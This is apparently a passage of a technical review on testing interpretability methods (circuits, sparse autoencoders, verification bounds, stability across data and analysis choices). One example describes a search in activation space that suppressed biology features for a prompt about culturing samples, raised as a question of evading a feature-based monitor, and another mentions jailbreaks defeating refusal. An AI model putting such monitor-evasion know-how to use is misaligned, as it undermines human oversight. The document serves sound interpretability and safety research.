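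The tests a simplified model must pass depend on its purpose. Fresh samples are enough for forecasting what the network will do if its inputs stay similar. An engineer who wants to steer a network after its release needs tests on new kinds of input, because users will write things that no test set contained. Offering the model as an explanation requires the same tests, because an explanation should also account for unfamiliar inputs on which the network still succeeds. Assurance requires checking the worst case, especially if someone may choose inputs to defeat the model. It also requires tests on new kinds of input, because the worst case near a familiar input gives no information about inputs far from it.

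A circuit's score varies even between samples of the same kind of input. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates this variation by resampling a test set twice and scoring the same circuit on both versions. The median difference was 5.6 percentage points, so a smaller drop on a new kind of input is weak evidence that a circuit has failed there. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score can also be the one that reproduces the network's behaviour less well on held-out inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds this in between 13% and 24% of comparisons between two circuits, and suggests that the interventions used to compute the score are one reason.

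### Matching brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that new kinds of input can change how well a simplified model matches the original network. They trained small two-layer networks on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. For example, after "([]{", the only valid closing bracket is "}". The attention head in the second layer is mainly responsible for finding the open bracket.

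An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a list of numbers from the current position, called a query, with a list from each earlier position, called a key. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways. The first kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys of 1,000 training sequences varied most. The second sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. The third left the queries and keys unchanged but made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. They then ran the network with the simplified head and counted how often it predicted the same bracket as the original network.

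On fresh sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, four directions were enough for the simplified network to agree with the original almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. At nesting depths of 11 and 12, a version with eight directions made mistakes where the original succeeded. Anyone relying on these versions would have underestimated the network. A version that put all the attention on one position matched the network on new patterns but did slightly better than it on deeper nesting, so relying on that version would have led them to overestimate the network.

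The few directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which is enough for familiar sequences. Computing the directions from more varied sequences might have helped, but the choice of sequences can't explain the whole failure, because the version that concentrates the attention used no data and still failed on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer networks trained on Java code. When they simplified one head at a time, agreement with the original was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the network had to copy something exactly. Simplifying one head that seemed to copy earlier words reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable gap, perhaps because code written by people contains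 other clues to the correct bracket. New inputs therefore lower agreement only when the network relies on details that the simplification dropped.

These networks were tiny, but later work has found the same weakness in larger ones. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a case in which a feature for refusing harmful requests found in chat transcripts failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Familiar data can also leave a feature's meaning ambiguous. In their example, if all the doctors in a translation network's training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that responds to them could represent either the profession or the gender.

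*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features do worse than ones built on ordinary activations when the data change. Researchers have tried retraining the autoencoder on the new data, training it on text the network generated, and giving more weight to rare samples. The paper's own method adjusts only the autoencoder's decoder, which reconstructs the activations. These methods all widen the range of inputs on which the simplified model works, but researchers still have to find where that range ends.

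### Looking for the worst case

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the worst case near ordinary sentences. They tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders for GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek's R1. These language models have between 124 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In each sentence they picked a target word with several meanings and changed the words before it. A minor change replaced one word with a dictionary synonym, and a medium change replaced all the content words. For a major change, a language model rephrased the sentence.

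They compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after the change. Their measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of features in both lists by the number in either. If $s$ of the 20 features remain, the index is $s/(40-s)$. These are the averages over layers for the sparse autoencoders:

| Network | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |
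| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.13 means about 5. In GPT-2's worst layer, the index was 0.27 after a minor change and 0.05, or about two features, after a major one. Ladner and Althoff conclude that minor changes flip the dominant features in all five families. This conclusion fits GPT-2's autoencoder better than Gemma 2's, which kept 17 or 18 of its 20 features after a minor change.

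For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that all its reworded variants produced and noted the lowest and highest value in every dimension. These ranges define a box in activation space. The figures come from searching this box for the point that changed the top features most, not directly from the reworded sentences. Because the box has 768 dimensions, it contains a great many combinations of values that no sentence produces.

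Their main example is a prompt asking how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment sold online, and the minor change replaces "someone" with "somebody". For the original prompt, four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 concerned biology, including mold growth and cell biology. A search aimed at suppressing those four found a point in the box where none of them remained in the top eight. This does not show that writing "somebody" would hide the topic from a person monitoring the features.

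A change in the features may be correct. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word for 21% of the minor rewordings, and a faithful replacement should reflect such changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured directly how far the replacement's output can be from the original's.

### How reachability analysis bounds the error

A search can find a large error but can't rule out a larger one. Reachability analysis can, because it calculates a set that is certain to contain every output that a whole box of inputs can produce. Ladner and Althoff call a sparse autoencoder $\delta$-equivalent to the network on a box $B$ if

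$$\max_j \,\big|\,h_j - \mathrm{SAE}(h)_j\,\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in B ,$$

where $j$ runs over the dimensions of the activation vector $h$. For a transcoder, they compare the output with that of the MLP it replaces.

The verifier, a program that carries out the proof, sends the same box through the original and the replacement and subtracts one result from the other. It tracks linear steps exactly. At each nonlinear unit, it encloses the curve between two parallel lines and adds the gap between the lines to its uncertainty. If the final set of differences lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ in every dimension, the bound holds for every point in the box.

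The uncertainty added at each unit can make the bound much larger than the true error. Suppose the original passes on a number $x$ unchanged and the replacement computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which also equals $x$. If $x$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the verifier can only place $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ between $x/2$ and $x/2 + 1/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ between $-x/2$ and $-x/2 + 1/2$. If it treats the two uncertainties as independent, the replacement's output could lie anywhere from $x - 1/2$ to $x + 1/2$. The best bound it can prove is 0.5, although the true error is zero. If $x$ lies between 1 and 3, neither unit's input crosses zero, so the units add no uncertainty and the verifier proves an error of exactly zero.

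Ladner and Althoff estimated how loose the proved bound was by comparing it with the largest error that a search could find, since the true worst case lies between them. In the first layer of Llama's autoencoder, after minor changes, the median error found by search was 0.055 and the median bound was 0.225, a factor of about four. After major changes, they were 0.187 and 1.935, a factor of about ten. Both the search error and the bound rise in later layers of the networks they tested, so the replacements do become less faithful there.

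The bound also depends heavily on the size of the box. Ladner and Althoff tried boxes of equal width in every dimension around the activations in layer 6 of GPT-2. They compared OpenAI's published autoencoder with a version they had trained further. Their training method passes a whole box through the autoencoder and penalizes the size of the resulting set of errors.

| Half-width of the box | Median bound, published autoencoder | Median bound, after further training |
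|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

A bound of 51,200 for a box with a half-width of 0.5 is useless. The verifier starts its search for a provable bound at 100 and doubles it after each failure, so it doubled nine times to reach this one. The boxes made from reworded sentences have a median half-width of 0.69 in their widest dimension. For those boxes, the further training cut the median bound by about 90%, to roughly 50, which is still large. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but made reconstruction of the unchanged sentences slightly worse. Even so, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2's own sensitivity to rewording.

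Each proof covers one layer, within a box built from sampled activations. To cover the whole network, researchers would have to show that every output from one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the boxes are about five times too small for that. The bounds also do not apply to next-token scores, so researchers would have to work out how much the later layers could magnify the error before using the bounds in the margin rule.

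### Proving that a circuit stays faithful

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved bounds on the final scores for small image classifiers, not language models. They call a circuit input-robust if its scores stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the network's for every image in a region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. They join the circuit and the full network at a shared input, hold the components outside the circuit at fixed values, and use a verifier to check whether any image in the region makes the two sets of scores differ by more than $\delta$.

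They found the circuit by starting with the whole network and removing one component at a time, as long as what was left passed the check. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a check that takes less compute and looks only at sampled images. They tested how many of the resulting circuits were faithful throughout the region, using 100 batches of images from each of four datasets: small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). Circuit size is the average number of neurons for MNIST and the average number of image filters for the other datasets.

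| Dataset | Sampled check: faithful throughout | Sampled check: size | Sampled check: time | Proved: size | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the proved circuits were faithful throughout, by construction. They had only one to three more components on average than the circuits from the sampled check, so that check had removed a few parts that looked unnecessary on the sampled images but mattered on nearby ones.

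Researchers also make a false assumption when they hold the components outside a circuit at fixed values, and it can fail in the same way. Hadad and colleagues let those values vary over everything the components could produce for a region of images. Depending on the dataset, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by fixing the values at zero or an average stayed faithful, compared with all of the circuits found with the verifier.

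These bounds apply to the scores, so researchers can use them directly in the margin rule to show where in the region the network must give the circuit's top answer. The guarantee is for a fixed circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that whether researchers would find the same circuit from different examples is a separate question.

### Sampled tests and proved bounds

In the experiments by Hadad and colleagues, proof took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling. Sampling also works for networks of any size and for any inputs researchers can collect. Random tests can put a limit on the failure rate for inputs from one source, but they can miss rare faults, and the limit doesn't apply to inputs chosen to cause a failure.

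Searching for failures works better against such an opponent, but a search that finds none doesn't give a failure rate or guarantee that none exist, because a better search might find one. Only a proof covers every point in a region, including untested ones. But the region has to contain the inputs that matter. For example, a proof about small changes to each pixel in a photo of a traffic sign doesn't cover a photo of the same sign from another angle.

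A failed proof doesn't show that the simplified model is wrong, since the verifier's bound may be too loose. Combining a proof with a search is more informative, because the search gives a lower bound on the worst error and the proof gives an upper bound. For a typical sentence with a minor change, the worst error in the first layer of Llama's autoencoder is between 0.055 and 0.225. The autoencoder therefore meets a tolerance of 0.3 and fails one of 0.05, but a tighter proof or a better search is needed to determine whether it meets 0.1.

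Verifiers can't yet prove anything useful about a whole language model of the size that companies now deploy. The only options are sampling and searching, which can't provide a worst-case guarantee. They can support a prediction about ordinary use if the test inputs resemble those the model receives in practice.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Even a careful test misleads people if researchers overstate what it showed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder", whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence for a claim on one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

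Their example is a network's refusal of harmful requests. A classifier that predicts refusals from the network's activations provides evidence only of association. If changing the activations changes how often the network refuses, researchers can claim that the intervention works on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the network's refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a network's safety training. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, for instance that a certain change would have made the network refuse a prompt it answered.

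Researchers can run a network again on the same prompt with only the chosen activations changed, which doctors can't do with a patient. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as especially hard to verify, but for a single prompt this seems too pessimistic. The difficulty is in showing that the result holds for other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to assert more than the methods had shown. Some papers, for instance, generalized from a single source of inputs. The estimate depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes". They also argue, against the pragmatic view, that success on a proxy task carries over to the real problem only if no other internal explanation could pass the task and then fail in use.

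### Writing down a domain of validity

Researchers can prevent much of this by publishing a domain of validity with the simplified model. It should state which prediction the model makes, for which inputs and under which interventions, how much error counts as agreement, and whether the evidence is a sampled rate or a proof. It should also list known failures. The bracket experiment by Friedman and colleagues would support a statement like this one:

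> We tested sequences of up to 30 brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting no deeper than ten. Each sequence's pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. When we reduced the second layer's queries and keys to four dimensions, the network predicted the same bracket as the original in nearly 100% of sampled cases, averaged over three trained networks. Agreement was clearly lower for new patterns and deeper nesting. We did not intervene on other parts of the network or prove a worst-case bound.

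A full version would replace "nearly 100%" with the exact rate and its confidence interval. An inadequate statement of the same result would be:

> The network tracks nesting depth in four dimensions and uses them to match brackets.

The second statement doesn't specify which inputs it covers or how much error it allows, so a reader could reasonably apply it to brackets nested twelve deep, where even the eight-dimensional version does poorly. It is also a claim about how the network works, but the experiment showed only that the simplified version gives the same answers on familiar sequences.

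A user can also check whether a new sequence falls within the first statement by counting its depth and looking up its pattern, but "ordinary English text" allows no such check. For a language model, researchers could record the range of each activation during their tests and flag any input that goes outside those ranges. This would catch some unfamiliar inputs, but an input inside every range may still combine the values in a way that no test covered. Only a proof covering every combination of values within the ranges would justify relying on the simplified model for such an input.

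## Changing the data sample and the analysis choices

A simplified model also depends on choices that other competent researchers could have made differently. To find a circuit, researchers choose the example texts and their wording, what to substitute for a component's output when they knock it out (the ablation method), how to score the damage (the metric), and how many components to keep. Many methods also need a random seed, a number that determines which examples the computer draws or the values an autoencoder starts training with. If changing one of these choices changes a conclusion, the conclusion reflects the analysis as well as the network. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the analysis with other defensible choices.

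Reruns can differ in the circuit's components, in its function (what it computes when researchers run it alone), and in the prediction researchers draw from it. If two heads do the same job, one analysis may keep the first head and another the second, so the components change while the function stays the same. Two circuits can also give the same answers on ordinary text but support different predictions about the effect of removing a head, as the indirect-object circuits with and without backup heads do.

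For researchers to rely on a prediction, only the prediction itself has to be stable. If it concerns only the network's answer to a new sentence, it doesn't matter whether the model's components change with the data sample or the analysis choices. But if the components do change, researchers can't claim that the behaviour happens in particular layers.

### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually measure how far two circuits have the same components with the Jaccard index, which Ladner and Althoff used to compare lists of features. For circuits, researchers generally apply it to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. If one circuit has edges A, B, C and D and another has C, D, E and F, they share two of six distinct edges, so the index is 0.33, even though each circuit contains half of the other's edges. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means that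 each contains about 89% of the other's edges.

Differences in circuit size also lower the index. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside a circuit of 10,000, the index is only 0.001. A low value may therefore mean that two analyses found different parts of the network, or just that one kept more edges.

### Resampling the data

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats finding a circuit as an estimation problem. An edge's importance on a single input is how much the output changes when the edge's value is replaced with its value on a corrupted version of that input. Researchers want the average importance over all inputs of a certain kind, but they can only estimate it from a sample. They keep the edges with the highest estimated averages, so a small error near the cut-off can add an edge to the circuit or remove one.

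Méloux and colleagues calculated these importances exactly for GPT-2 small. An edge's importance varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Exact calculation is too slow for most purposes, so researchers usually estimate the importances from gradients, a technique called edge attribution patching. The standard deviation of these estimates was often larger than their mean.

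The researchers then studied whole circuits in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The three tasks were indirect object identification, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year than the one given. For each task, they built 100 datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws examples at random from the original dataset and allows repeats. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The circuit error is the proportion of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the network's.

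| How the data changed | Mean circuit error | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.440 | 0.561 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.300 | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.150 | 0.799 |

Surprisingly, resampling the original examples changed the circuits more than replacing them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives changes in wording better than the individual edges survive sampling noise. There are also simpler explanations. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct original examples, so it carries less information than a fresh dataset of the same size. The researchers also didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Circuits for that task had errors of around 0.75 in one of the Llama networks, so leaving the task out probably lowered the average error in the last row.

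They also kept the data fixed and changed the settings of the discovery method. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the task about years, six of seven settings produced circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20. Yet one of these six had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit, so the error scores did not reveal how much the circuits differed.

The instability of the circuits for indirect object identification in the same network is less informative. These circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and their outputs differed from the network's on at least 69% of inputs. When circuits reproduce a behaviour this badly, the differences between them are little evidence of how the network produces it.

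Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their own experiments averaged well below that. More data or better estimates might remove part of the variation, so they don't conclude that several circuits must be equally correct. They also point out that the index counts every edge equally, so it could obscure a stable core among edges that vary between samples.

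### Thousands of defensible analyses

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly insignificant details of the ablation method greatly changed a circuit's faithfulness score, and concluded that such scores partly reflect the researcher's methods. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) used software released by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders to vary seven choices at once for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

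Mahale varied the objective used to score edges, the ablation method, the kind of corrupted prompt, the metric, the rule for setting the circuit's size, the wording, and the seed, which determined the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run. This gave 15,840 analyses that the software could carry out. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the size rule, which left 7,561 circuits.

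A simple program turned each circuit into a statement of the sort that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The statement gave the part of the network where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the proportion of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. If three of five analyses point to early layers and two to late ones, six of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 60%. In general, if $n_c$ of $N$ analyses give statement $c$,

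$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)} .$$

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, described a distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in late layers. Mahale proposes that a company should file such a statement only if a large enough share of the defensible analyses produce it, at least 80% on the most lenient standard considered. Requiring everyone to use the same metric, the most influential of the seven choices, would still leave a flip rate of 59.4%, and fixing the seed alone would make almost no difference.

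Much of this disagreement arises because the circuits differed in size, from 10 to 10,000 of the network's 32,491 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, against 42.3% for randomly chosen edges, so the circuits do contain information about the network. But they are more stable than random sets only up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random sets are more stable, because a random set that large touches nearly every component and so almost always leads to the same statement.

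Size also affects the overlap between circuits. About 18% of the pairs consist of a circuit with 10 edges and one with 10,000, and for these the Jaccard index can't exceed 0.001. The low median index of 0.04 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the circuits disagree almost completely.

To compare function, Mahale checked whether two circuits succeeded on the same sentences. They agreed in 60% of cases, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. Unrelated circuits with the same success rates would agree nearly as often, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

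$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} .$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.015, so Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The study covers one network and one task. Mahale had planned a smaller repetition on another network, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it.

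### Different circuits with the same function

Two months earlier, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion on another task. The researchers studied copying in five Pythia networks with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the network should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. With three samples per condition for each network, they obtained 75 circuits.

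ACDC finds a circuit by going through a network's edges one at a time and deleting each one whose removal changes the output probabilities by less than a threshold. The circuits it found from different bands had a mean Jaccard index of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the network. Circuits from two samples of the same band were hardly more alike, with an index of 0.39 to 0.80. In the largest network, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from one band.

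Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the different edges in these circuits mean that the network copies rare and common words in different ways. They started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges did something special for, say, rare tokens, they should help mainly with rare tokens. But the gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own condition.

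In the four larger networks, the edges shared by all five conditions fell short on accuracy, and using every edge that appeared in at least three conditions recovered 99% of the shortfall. The researchers also copied activations from one prompt into another, both within a band and between bands. In the same four networks, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between the two cases.

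To check that these tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small networks on a task with two rules. The first token indicated whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorized one. In six networks, knocking out components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The tests correctly showed this separation, as edges specific to one rule did nothing for the other. The tests are therefore unlikely to miss two entirely separate mechanisms, though they might miss a subtler difference.

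The circuits for copying weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest network, circuits found with rarer tokens were 92% accurate on common ones, but those found with common tokens were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-token circuits kept more edges. They may well be right, but someone using a circuit to predict answers still has to know which tokens it came from. In a smaller study of verb agreement, different circuits again worked almost equally well across bands, but the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five networks.

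The researchers also found that the same circuit can score very differently depending on which edges the test includes. One can run a circuit with only its selected edges, or with every outgoing edge of each component that has at least one selected edge. The second, more permissive test raised the accuracy of the fully shared edges by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### How far the two studies conflict

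The studies agree that the components are unstable. They disagree less about function than it appears, partly because they varied different things. Mahale mostly changed the method and kept the task data similar, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the data and used a single method, with one threshold for each network.

The quality of the circuits also differed. A third of Mahale's circuits had just 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, close to chance for a choice between two names. There is no reason to expect circuits performing at chance to succeed on the same sentences. In the four larger Pythia networks, every copying circuit kept at least 80% of the network's accuracy.

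Mahale and Méloux and colleagues both used edge attribution patching and related techniques. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one of these techniques on copying, its circuits had at most 15% accuracy in the four larger networks, while ACDC circuits of the same size reached 88–96%. Some of the instability that Mahale and Méloux and colleagues found could therefore come from circuits that don't work well, although results on copying may not carry over to other tasks.

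Even the agreement figures are closer than the conclusions suggest. As the accuracy of Mahale's circuits rose to 95%, the share of sentences that two circuits both got right or both got wrong rose to 92%. For copying in the four larger Pythia networks, it was 78–93%. Kappa stayed below 0.05 in Mahale's study even for accurate circuits, so they still failed on different sentences. Almost any of them could be used to predict the network's usual answer, but not to find where the network fails, because GPT-2 small gets nearly all these sentences right and most of the errors are made only by the circuits.

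The studies also tested different conclusions. Mahale's statements are about where a circuit lies and how big it is, so they can be true of one circuit and false of another that computes the same thing. This is a serious problem for a company that has to report where a decision comes from, but a much smaller one for the claim that a network copies by finding an earlier occurrence of the same pattern, because that claim doesn't depend on a particular list of edges. To settle the open question about function, researchers could repeat Mahale's analyses on several tasks, discard the circuits that perform badly, and test each remaining circuit on the data used to find the others.

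Instability might also come from the network itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Sun found that the stability of a network's circuits across inputs predicts how well the network generalizes. A network that has learned one general method might use more similar parts across inputs than one that has learned a collection of special cases. However, Sun didn't test whether the differing circuits computed different things, so this interpretation is a guess.

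### Guaranteeing the same circuit

Rerunning an analysis on a hundred datasets shows only what happens on those hundred. *Certified Circuits* offers a guarantee that covers every dataset someone could make from the original by adding, removing or replacing up to a certain number of examples.

The procedure runs an ordinary discovery method many times (1,000 in the experiments), deleting each example independently with probability $p$ before each run. It includes a component in the circuit if the component appears in more than a proportion $\tau$ of the runs, and excludes it if the component is absent from more than that proportion. Otherwise it abstains, and the component isn't part of the final circuit.

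A short argument shows why this works. Suppose someone changes $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$ the procedure happens to delete all of them, and then the change makes no difference to the run. The proportion of runs that include a component can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. If it was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge \tfrac12$, which is equivalent to

$$r\le\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} .$$

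With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, the settings for image classifiers, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed example. With $p=0.99$ and $\tau=0.9$, the settings for GPT-2 small on the task about years, the guarantee covers 50 changed examples.

With a dataset of only 100 prompts, deleting 99% of them leaves an average of one prompt per run. Taken literally, the procedure would leave none in more than a third of the runs. The guarantee therefore applies to the components a method selects from almost no data, not to the circuit it would find with all 100 prompts.

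The proof in *Certified Circuits* also falls short of the paper's claim that the circuit itself will not change. It shows only that most runs would still include or exclude the same components. A component that appeared in 96% of runs before the change might appear in only 60% afterward. Most runs would still include it, but the procedure would now abstain and drop it.

The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples, not to the ablation method, the metric or the size of the circuit. Even paraphrasing all 100 prompts counts as 100 replacements, which is more than any of the limits in the experiments allow. And stability doesn't imply faithfulness, because a useless method that returned the same ten edges for any data would pass however many examples were changed.

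Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness separately. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary ones on three tasks and had 38–75% fewer edges. The image results are harder to interpret. On photographs that are especially hard for classifiers, the full network recognized 7% of the objects, while the certified circuits recognized 94%. But each circuit was built for one kind of object and tested only on pictures of it, so a circuit that always named that object would have scored 100%. And when a circuit correctly classifies pictures that the network misclassifies, it is an inaccurate model of the network on those pictures.

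### Seeds, settings and wording

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, propose three measures of stability. The first compares results from different random seeds. If $\mathcal F_i$ is the set of features or components found with seed $i$, and $\mathrm{Align}$ measures the similarity of two sets, the agreement over $K$ seeds is

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{Align}(\mathcal F_i,\mathcal F_j) .$$

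For circuits, the similarity could be the Jaccard index. Sparse autoencoders need a different measure, because two training runs list their features in different orders and rarely learn exactly the same direction. Barez and colleagues describe how Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize the overall similarity between paired directions. A feature with no close partner may depend on the seed.

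The review lists this kind of instability among the known failings of sparse autoencoders. A prediction about the effect of removing a named feature should therefore also hold for the closest matching feature in a second autoencoder.

The second measure applies to a method's settings. It takes the highest and lowest values of some result across the settings and divides the difference by the mean:

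$$\frac{\max_\omega \mathrm{Metric}(\omega)-\min_\omega \mathrm{Metric}(\omega)}{\text{mean of }\mathrm{Metric}(\omega)} .$$

The seven errors of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for the task about years range from 0.19 to 0.41, with a mean of 0.23, so the sensitivity is 0.96. Leaving out a single setting lowers the sensitivity to 0.05. Even then, one of the remaining circuits and the median circuit share less than a tenth of their combined edges. A stable score is therefore no evidence of stable components, and researchers need to measure both.

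The third measure is for paraphrases. A researcher measures the effect $s$ of an intervention on several wordings of the same prompt, calculates

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathbb E[s^2]} ,$$

and averages the result over prompts. If an intervention changes the logit difference by 2 with one wording and by 4 with another, the consistency is $1-1/10=0.9$. If it changes the difference by 3 in opposite directions, the consistency is 0. This measure is closest to what matters for a prediction, because it concerns an effect on the network and not the contents of a circuit.

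### Which reruns to report

Nobody can try every combination of choices, but a small set of reruns would cover the main sources of instability in these studies:

| Change | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Examples | 100 bootstrap samples and one newly generated dataset |
| Wording | One paraphrase of every prompt |
| Ablation method and metric | Two of each, in all four combinations |
| Size of the circuit | Half and double the chosen size |
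| Random seed | Three, for anything that involves training or random choices |
| Comparison | Random circuits of the same size |

For each change, researchers should report the average overlap between circuits, how well each circuit works on the data used to find the others, and how many of the analyses support the prediction. They should choose the options before seeing the results and count the analyses that yield no circuit, since more than half of Mahale's yielded none. They should also compare circuits of the same size when possible.

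The computing time needed for repeated runs depends on the method. Methods that score each example separately can store the scores and average them again for each new sample. In *Certified Circuits*, 1,000 such runs on an image classifier took only 2.4 times as long as one. ACDC has to repeat its whole search for each sample, and Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to find the circuits for copying. Researchers using such a method may only be able to repeat the search a few times.

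Suppose 100 bootstrap samples give circuits with a mean Jaccard index of 0.5. Each circuit keeps about 90% of the network's accuracy on the other samples, and 98 of them imply that knocking out a certain head will reverse the network's answer. The list of edges is then too unstable to publish as the network's mechanism, but the prediction about that head is stable under resampling. If the prediction holds in only two of the four combinations of ablation method and metric, the researchers should name those two alongside it. 98 out of 100 isn't the probability that the prediction is true, because all the samples came from one dataset and every analysis could share the same false assumption.

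## Putting omitted detail back

Rerunning an analysis can't expose a false assumption that every run shares. To test such an assumption, researchers have to replace it with a more realistic one and see whether the prediction still holds, which is called de-idealization. This works best on one assumption at a time, because if several change and the prediction fails, researchers can't tell which one it depended on.

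### The Bohr model and its corrections

The philosopher Ernan McMullin set out the standard account of de-idealization in 1985. His main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which Luo and Chua (2026) examine in detail in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*. Bohr treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and motionless. His electron circled it in definite orbits without radiating energy, which classical physics forbids. It also obeyed Newton's laws, although the real electron moves fast enough for relativity to have some effect. The model still predicted, correctly to three figures, the Rydberg constant, which determines the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits.

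Some of these assumptions are easy to correct. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and allowing for its finite mass changes the predicted energies by only about 0.05%. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity. His model agrees with Bohr's when the electron is slow, so the main energy levels didn't depend on ignoring relativity. It also predicted fine structure, a slight splitting of the lines in hydrogen's spectrum, which Bohr's model missed. Adding relativity therefore supported using Bohr's model for the main energy levels but showed that it was unfit for predicting fine structure.

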